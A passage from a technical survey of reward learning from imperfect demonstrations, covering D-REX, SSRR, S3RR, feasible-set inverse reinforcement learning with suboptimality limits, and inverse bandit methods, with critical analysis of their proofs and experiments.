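Ranking takes effort, and many existing recordings have no ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method that generates the ranking automatically. D-REX first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator's actions. It then runs this policy many times with increasing noise. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, then uses T-REX to train a reward function on the ranked runs.

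Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. Let J* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's average return. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The condition is

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The term ε_Φ compares the learned policy with the best one. It is the largest difference between them in the expected discounted total of any feature. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best conceivable return is 100. A reward error of 0.1 then contributes 20 to the right-hand side, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator loses more than 20.

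In effect, the condition requires the learner's worst possible loss to be smaller than the demonstrator's actual loss. It does not involve rankings, and nobody can check it without knowing the true reward.

A second result, meant to show why rankings help, overstates how quickly they narrow down the possible rewards. It implies that each randomly chosen comparison, correctly ranked, halves the rewards that remain, so ten would leave about 0.1%. The proof assumes that comparisons rule out all false rewards equally often, but few comparisons contradict a reward that is close to the true one. With two features and comparisons in uniformly random directions, the share of possible rewards left after k comparisons averages 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% after ten.

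In experiments, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Hopper's return rose from 1,168 to 2,072 and HalfCheetah's from 188 to 973. The other seven tasks were Atari games, for which Brown and colleagues also trained a program that simply received 1 point for every time step it survived:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
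| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a program rewarded only for surviving beat the best demonstration, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that D-REX learned what the game rewards. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence, because a program can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing. As with T-REX, the scores come from the best of three training runs.

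D-REX also needed some human help with the ranking. Without it, the trained program sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

### How D-REX can reward a bad habit

D-REX assumes that the clone performs worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support this with measurements, which show a nearly steady decline in the tasks they tested, and with a calculation. Suppose there are n actions in each state, one of them is best, and the clone picks it with probability q. With noise ε, the share of wrong actions is

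(1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n.

This share rises with ε only if q is greater than 1/n, that is, if the clone chooses the best action more often than it would by chance. The calculation assumes that q is the same in every state, which rules out systematic errors in particular situations. It also counts wrong actions, not the reward they lose. Brown and colleagues prove only that an upper bound on the lost reward rises with noise.

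The woman in the earlier example drives to work by the old road out of habit. A clone of her always takes that road, so q is 0 for this decision and noise improves the choice. D-REX can go wrong here even if noise makes her driving worse overall.

Suppose the new road adds 1 to the reward and a wrong turn subtracts 5. Each morning she decides separately which road to take and whether to turn correctly, and she never takes a wrong turn. With noise ε, the clone takes the new road with probability ε/2 and makes a wrong turn with probability ε/2, so its average reward changes by 0.5ε − 2.5ε, or −2ε. Performance therefore falls steadily with noise, as D-REX assumes.

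But as the runs get noisier, mornings on the new road and wrong turns increase equally. A learner trained only on the noise ranking therefore gives both the same negative weight, as if the driver disliked the new road as much as a wrong turn. Generating more runs only makes the learner more confident in these weights.

T-REX could recover the right signs if a person who knew her preferences ranked the same runs. Among runs with equally many wrong turns, that person would rank those with more mornings on the new road higher. This would add information that her behavior does not contain, whereas the noise ranking is based only on the assumption that whatever the clone usually does is good.

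Brown and colleagues ran into a systematic error of this kind in Breakout, where a clone without noise could get stuck because it failed to launch a new ball after losing one. They therefore started the Atari noise levels at 2% instead of zero.

### SSRR and S3RR

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If three runs have different noise levels and the rewards of the best and worst are fixed, the pairwise loss is smallest when the middle run's reward is exactly halfway between them. The result is the same whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%.

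The result assumes that each run's reward can vary independently of the others. In D-REX, however, a network computes rewards from states, and a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a run with none, so their rewards will usually be close. The bias in the loss is real, but its effect on the learned reward is smaller than the objection implies.

Their alternative, SSRR, estimates how performance falls with noise. It first fits an initial reward and policy to the demonstrations with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. It adds noise to that policy, scores the noisy runs with the initial reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

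σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level. The final reward is a network trained so that each run's total matches the curve.

When Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in ten environments, such curves explained 99.6% of the variation in true performance, compared with 81.2% under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. They also measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones:

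| Task | SSRR | D-REX | D-REX with SSRR's noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | −0.023 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.621 | 0.199 |

On Hopper, most of the improvement came from better training runs, since D-REX did nearly as well as SSRR when it used them. On Ant, the same runs made D-REX much worse. SSRR's policies earned 2.6 to 3.3 times as much as the best demonstration, and D-REX's earned 1.3 to 1.8 times. For both methods, Chen and colleagues chose, out of five attempts, the reward that correlated best with the true reward, which nobody could do in practice.

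They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke by guiding it through five imperfect strokes. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts, and in those it returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

SSRR would not correct the driver's habit. Its initial reward comes from her behavior, so it already favors the old road. The curve changes how much worse the noisy runs appear, but their order stays the same.

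Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, pointed out two problems with random noise. It has little effect unless it comes at an important moment, and it does not produce the worst behavior. A robot that moves at random, for example, stays roughly where it is, which is better than running backward.

Their new version, S3RR, instead made policies worse in systematic ways, by training them on fewer demonstrations, with smaller networks, or with a stronger penalty on the network's weights. With the weight penalty, the reward learned for HalfCheetah had a correlation of 0.996 with the true one, and the policy earned 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. SSRR had earned 2,853, but from a different set of demonstrations.

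On Ant, all three versions earned less than 960, compared with 1,560 for the best demonstration. The version with fewer demonstrations failed even though its reward had a correlation of 0.941 with the true reward, so a high correlation does not guarantee a useful reward. The assumed order of the policies could also be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while one trained with a penalty of 10 acted randomly.

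### Rankings since 2025

Researchers still use these methods as components and as benchmarks. *TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX's reward model to add rewards to existing recordings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces pairwise rankings with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". On simulated robots, its method matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings or preferences. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) does without rankings and trains a policy to beat the demonstrations on every cost, such as a lunar lander's distance from its pad, but someone must specify which features are costs.

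Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, keep D-REX's noise ranking but check it against the task's outcome. They discard any pair in which the run ranked higher had a lower score or was less successful. If the score counted travel time, this would remove some of the misleading pairs in the driver's case. They also object to the rule that the piece taken from the better run must not start earlier than the piece from the worse one, because it prevents the learned reward from falling below its starting level when a player's position gets worse. In a simulated game of capture the flag, their method did significantly better than earlier ones.

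*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that ranking estimators like those in T-REX and D-REX can keep a constant error.

### Demonstrators of mixed, unknown skill

Another recent method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses differences between demonstrators instead of rankings. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different, unknown proportions. Suppose one waiter follows the good policy 90% of the time and another 10%. An action that belongs only to the good policy is nine times as common in the first waiter's recordings. A network trained to guess which waiter produced an action therefore also learns which actions come from the same policy.

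The method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's proportion. But the recordings fit equally well if the two policies swap roles, so that the first waiter is the incompetent one. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same reversal for planners and rewards. To tell which policy is which, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five actions, though one was enough in their tests. The method then uses the scores as a reward to train a policy, and keeps updating them during training.

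Pan and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with six demonstrators each. The share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. The table compares the method's returns with those of the best alternative and of an imitation method that received only the good actions.

| Robot | Share of good actions | New method | Best alternative | Good actions only |
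|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10–90% | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 10–90% | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 10–90% | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 10–90% | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 5–15% | 5,932 | 1,473 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 5–15% | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 5–15% | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 5–15% | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

These are large gains, but the data fit the method's assumptions exactly. Pan and colleagues built each demonstrator by mixing actions from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. Real waiters would differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as how often they make them. The method also picks out good behavior already in the data, whereas the ranking methods are meant to improve on it. If every driver took the old road out of habit, the data would contain no example of the better choice.

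Pan and colleagues criticize D-REX for treating all demonstrations as equally skilled and for assuming that noise always makes performance worse, which may not hold in complex tasks. They add that D-REX trains its policy on a fixed reward, which can be unreliable in situations that the training runs never reached. The objections are reasonable, but Pan and colleagues tested neither D-REX nor T-REX, so their results do not show how much the objections matter.

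Their method also has a setting that resembles an assumed noise level: the fixed share of recorded actions that it treats as good during training. Pan and colleagues set this share to the true average, which a user would not know. On Ant, when 10% of the actions were good, assuming 5% barely changed the return, but assuming 20% cut it from 5,932 to 1,757. When half were good, assuming 30% lowered the return only from 6,085 to 5,809, but assuming 60% lowered it to 3,641.

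## Limits on suboptimality in place of a noise model

A ranking shows which of two demonstrators did better, but not how far either fell short of the best. Other methods assume only that a demonstrator loses at most some amount ε compared with the best policy, and they keep every reward for which this holds. The learner gets this set, usually called the feasible reward set, instead of a posterior. It needs no β and no assumption about which errors are likely or whether errors are independent.

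### Writing the limit as a constraint

To compute a loss, the learner needs to know how often the demonstrator does what. The occupancy measure gives the share of time a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ_t γ^t × 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The shares sum to 1. In the park, with γ = 0.9, a walker on the paved path has a share of 0.1 for the first step, 0.09 for the second and 0.081 for entering the café, and the remaining 0.729 falls after that. A policy's return is the sum of each share times its reward. The path earns 0.081 × 10 = 0.81 and the lawn 0.71. These are the earlier values of 8.1 and 7.1 multiplied by 1 − γ, so crossing the lawn loses 0.1 in these units.

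A reward R is feasible for a demonstrator with occupancy d if

max_d′ Σ d′(s, a) R(s, a) − Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ ε,

where the maximum runs over the occupancies of all possible policies. This amounts to a list of linear inequalities, so standard software can search the set efficiently.

### Two drivers with the same taste

If the same choice recurs every day, the occupancy is how often the person picks each option. Suppose two drivers have the same reward, and let x, between −1 and 1, be how much better the new road is than the old one. A driver who takes the new road with probability p loses (1 − p)x on average if x is positive and p|x| if it is negative. Limiting this loss to at most ε keeps x between −ε/p and ε/(1 − p).

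| | Takes the new road | Allowed loss ε | Possible x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 80% | 0.2 | −0.25 to 1 |
| Second driver | 20% | 0.4 | −1 to 0.5 |
| Both | | | −0.25 to 0.5 |

Given only the first driver's choice, the new road could still be far better, and given only the second driver's, the old road could be. The two choices together rule out a strong preference for either road.

These limits don't depend on how many mornings the learner watches, so a habit can't make the learner certain of something false. For example, the woman in the earlier case always drives the old road although the new one is better by 1. If the learner allows her a loss of 1, her true preference stays in the set of possible preferences even after a thousand mornings, though her driving gives no evidence for it.

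### Adding imperfect experts to a perfect one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. For each weaker expert i, the learner knows an upper bound ξ_i on how much less expected reward that expert earns than the optimal one from any starting state.

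In the simplest example, the optimal expert takes action 1, a weaker expert takes action 2, and each action's reward lies between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice implies that action 1's reward is at least as high as action 2's. If the weaker expert loses at most 0.5, action 1's reward is also at most 0.5 higher, which rules out a quarter of the reward pairs that were still possible. In general, if a weaker expert loses at most ξ and takes an action with probability π, and the optimal expert never takes that action, then the action can be at most ξ/π worse than the best one. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one gives no further information about the rewards.

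The limit ξ has to come from somewhere. Poiani and colleagues derive it in cases where the learner knows why the expert is weaker. For an expert who has the same reward but plans with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, they obtain

ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9, the total loss can't exceed 10, and the formula gives a limit below 10 only if γ′ is above 0.8. For the myopic walker with γ′ = 0.5, it gives 16, which excludes no rewards. Another suggestion is to derive ξ from how similar two experts' policies are, but any valid limit of that kind holds for every reward, so it can't exclude any.

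Poiani and colleagues prove that adding weaker experts never makes the feasible set of rewards easier to estimate, and can require many more samples if those experts rarely take some actions. In a small forest-management simulation, adding weaker experts greatly reduced how bad many of the unused actions could be, though the limits on the experts' suboptimality came from the true reward.

### Doing without the optimal expert

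*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not assume a perfect expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how suboptimal their behavior can be, and the learner keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. To fix the scale, the paper requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards can never grow. It shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator would lose more than its limit under some reward still in the set. For example, suppose the earlier demonstrators used 100 state–action pairs between them, and one reward in the set gives 1/100 for each of those pairs and nothing for any other. A new demonstrator that uses other pairs 20% of the time loses 0.002 under this reward, so any limit below 0.002 removes the reward from the set.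 A smaller set is better only if the declared limits are true, which the theorems assume.

The paper measures the remaining error by the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would suffer under any reward in the set. Its first guarantee says that this error is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* is the optimal occupancy, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, ε is the same average of their limits, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A driver who takes the better road 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The guarantee is useful only if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

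The second guarantee is for demonstrators who each know only part of the task. Take any rival reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k, and a reward R′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that:

- under R′, demonstrator k comes within δ of its limit
- changing from R′ to the rival increases the optimal policy's lead over k.

The rival then puts k above its limit and is excluded from the set. If every such rival is excluded, the error is at most δ.

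This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a rival reward function gives reward only for an action the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy scores zero under it and cannot outscore any demonstrator, so no demonstrator satisfies the second requirement. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error below the optimal policy's loss under such a rival. For a single choice between two roads, that loss is 1, the largest possible.

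Any set of limits also allows a scaled-down version of the same rival reward. If we mix the rival with a constant reward until no policy can lose more than the smallest ε in the data, every demonstrator satisfies its constraint, while the optimal policy loses that full ε. The error therefore can't fall below the smallest ε, unless the optimal policy loses even less than that under the unmixed rival. The method doesn't need a demonstrator who behaves like the optimal policy, but it still needs one who is known to lose little.

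Pooling partial knowledge can also fail to rule out the opposite of the true reward. Suppose there are three short cuts, each saving a minute, and three drivers who each know a different one. Every driver loses two minutes, so the learner sets the upper limit on each driver's loss to two. Under the opposite reward, each short cut adds a minute and every driver would lose only one, so this reward stays in the set too. If the learner also knew that each driver loses at least two minutes, that lower limit would exclude it. Poiani and colleagues show that their theory extends to lower limits, though with an optimal expert present.

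### How the other estimators can fail

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also proves that maximum entropy and ranking estimators can still have a large error on data for which the first guarantee is arbitrarily tight. Both proofs use a single repeated choice.

In the maximum entropy case, one driver takes the better, new road on 99% of mornings and has a suboptimality limit of 0.01. Two others always take the old road and have a limit of 1, which rules out no rewards. Under any reward in the feasible set, the old road is better by at most about 0.01. A maximum entropy learner that assumes β̂ = 1 for everyone pools the drivers' choices and infers that the old road is better by 0.71.

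The proof lets β̂ depend on the declared limit, much like the methods that give each demonstrator its own β, but any positive β̂ can fail. With β̂ = 10 for the good driver and 0.1 for the bad ones, about 100 bad drivers are enough to reverse the inferred preference. However, a limit of 1 means the driver's choices carry no information. A learner that accounted for this would set β̂ to 0 for the bad drivers and ignore them, as the feasible-set method does.

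The ranking case has three roads. The best driver always takes road 1, two middling drivers take road 2 on, say, 98% of mornings and road 1 otherwise, and the worst driver always takes road 3. The ranking places each of the first three drivers above the worst but doesn't include a comparison between the best driver and the middling ones. Two of the three comparisons mainly favor road 2, so the estimator gives it all the reward. Adding one comparison between the best driver and a middling one would put road 1 ahead. The data also include a flawless driver with a limit of 0, so the feasible-set method can identify the best road immediately. The example therefore shows that a ranking with missing comparisons can mislead, but not that ranking fails in general.

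### Choosing one reward from the set

A feasible set assigns no probabilities, so a learner that has to act must pick a reward from it by some other rule. It can't simply take any member, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint and makes all behavior equally good. The paper picks the reward that maximizes

Σ (d̄(s, a) − d_base(s, a)) R(s, a),

where d̄ is the demonstrators' average occupancy and d_base belongs to a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. If there is no natural baseline, the paper suggests a policy that acts at random.

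This rule brings back the problem that the limits avoided. The woman with the habit takes the old road more often than a random driver does, so the rule selects the strongest possible preference for the old road, even though her true preference is also in the set. The two drivers from the table take the new road half the time on average, so the rule gives no basis for choosing a preference for them.

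Comparisons between demonstrators can show which way the preference goes. The paper shows how to add the information that one demonstrator does better than another by at least a given margin. If the first driver in the table does better than the second by at least 0.1, then 0.6x ≥ 0.1, so x is at least 0.17 and the new road must be the better one. The limits on suboptimality still keep x from exceeding 0.5.

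### The grid and the arithmetic tools

The paper tests the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that lead to other squares. A demonstrator ignores any portal it does not know. In one test, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last. In the other, each knows a single, different portal. The learner receives 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

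| What the demonstrators know | Number of demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The paper attributes the fall from 0.389 to 0.043 to its second guarantee, but that guarantee can't explain a figure so low. Every demonstrator had ε = 0.1, even the one that knew all 20 portals, so under the worst reward in the set, the optimal policy still loses about 0.1. The low figures are for the one reward the selection rule picked. That rule probably favors rewards near the goal, since the demonstrators get there more often than a poor baseline does, and the map then determines the value of the portals.

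The comparison also puts maximum entropy at a disadvantage, because β was fixed at 1 and rewards had to sum to 1 over 2,000 state–action pairs. Even if all the reward is at the goal, a step toward it is worth at most about 1 more than standing still, so the model expects that step less than three times as often as standing still. The demonstrators were much more reliable. Because the reward's scale was fixed, as in the commuter example, the learner couldn't rescale the reward to compensate, so a fitted β might have done better. The measure also fails to penalize a constant reward, which would get a perfect score of 0.

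The second experiment trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer lists one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the other four. In the test, the trained model scores pairs of answers, one correct and one with a single wrong tool. Models trained with the feasible-set method scored the correct answer higher in 63.7% of pairs with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The method's overall average was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy and 50% expected from guessing.

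Much of this gap may come from the baseline policy. For this task, the baseline was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, which is the same mistake the demonstrators make. The selection rule therefore gave the method direct information that "unknown" is bad. The maximum entropy learner did not get this information, and most of the calls it learned from contained "unknown". A fairer test would give the baseline to both methods or to neither.

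### Where ε comes from

Somebody still has to choose a value for the limit ε, just as they would for β. If the second driver in the table really loses 0.64 because the new road is better by 0.8, a limit of 0.4 rules out the true reward, and more data will not correct the error. A limit that is too high is safer but may rule out almost no rewards.

The paper suggests tuning unknown limits by starting with mild values and lowering them while watching validation performance and how far the learner violates the constraints. A constant reward satisfies even a limit of 0, so the set of allowed rewards is never empty, and a limit that is too strict may not produce a contradiction. Validation performance is a better guide, but measuring it requires some knowledge of what the demonstrators want.

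Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's method, described earlier, puts a prior distribution on the unknown tolerance. This also restores probabilities over rewards, but the analyst must justify the prior.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A learner's losses shrink with practice, which suggests a limit on average loss that tightens over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies this case. A learner has low regret if its total loss over T choices is at most f(T), where f(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. If f(T) is √T, for example, the average loss over 10,000 choices is at most 0.01.

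Even assuming that the person has low regret is not enough to reveal the reward. An observer who always predicts that the person's last choice was the best one does almost as well as the person, with a total loss of at most 1 + f(T). But if a man eats lunch A every day, his regret is zero whether he prefers A slightly, strongly or not at all. The paper proves that whatever method the observer uses, there is a low-regret learner for which the observer's error about the reward never shrinks to zero.

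An observer who knows how people explore can find the missing information in the mistakes they make while learning. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) calls this task the inverse bandit problem, after the "bandit" problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that an observer can recover the payoffs from certain standard exploration methods. They also prove a limit on accuracy for any method. As Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) state it in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, the expected error for an option is at least 1/(16√N) when the learner tries that option N times on average, for N of at least 1. Better learners reveal less about inferior options because they try them less often. A good learner tries an inferior option only about log T times in T choices,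 so halving this limit can take an increase from 100 choices to 100 million.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore aim to recover what the learner currently believes about the options instead of their true payoffs. This works while the learner is still exploring, but the estimates become unstable once it settles on one option. The same instability appears in the Boltzmann model. Choosing A 99.9% of the time implies log odds of 6.9 and choosing it 99.99% of the time implies 9.2, but a few hundred choices are too few to distinguish these two rates.

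*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gets its positive result by returning to a noise model. It assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule and that their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer takes the logarithm of how often the person has picked each option, subtracts the average over the options, and divides by β. The average error goes to zero as long as the person keeps choosing every option with some minimum probability. But the observer must know β to infer the correct size of the differences in reward.
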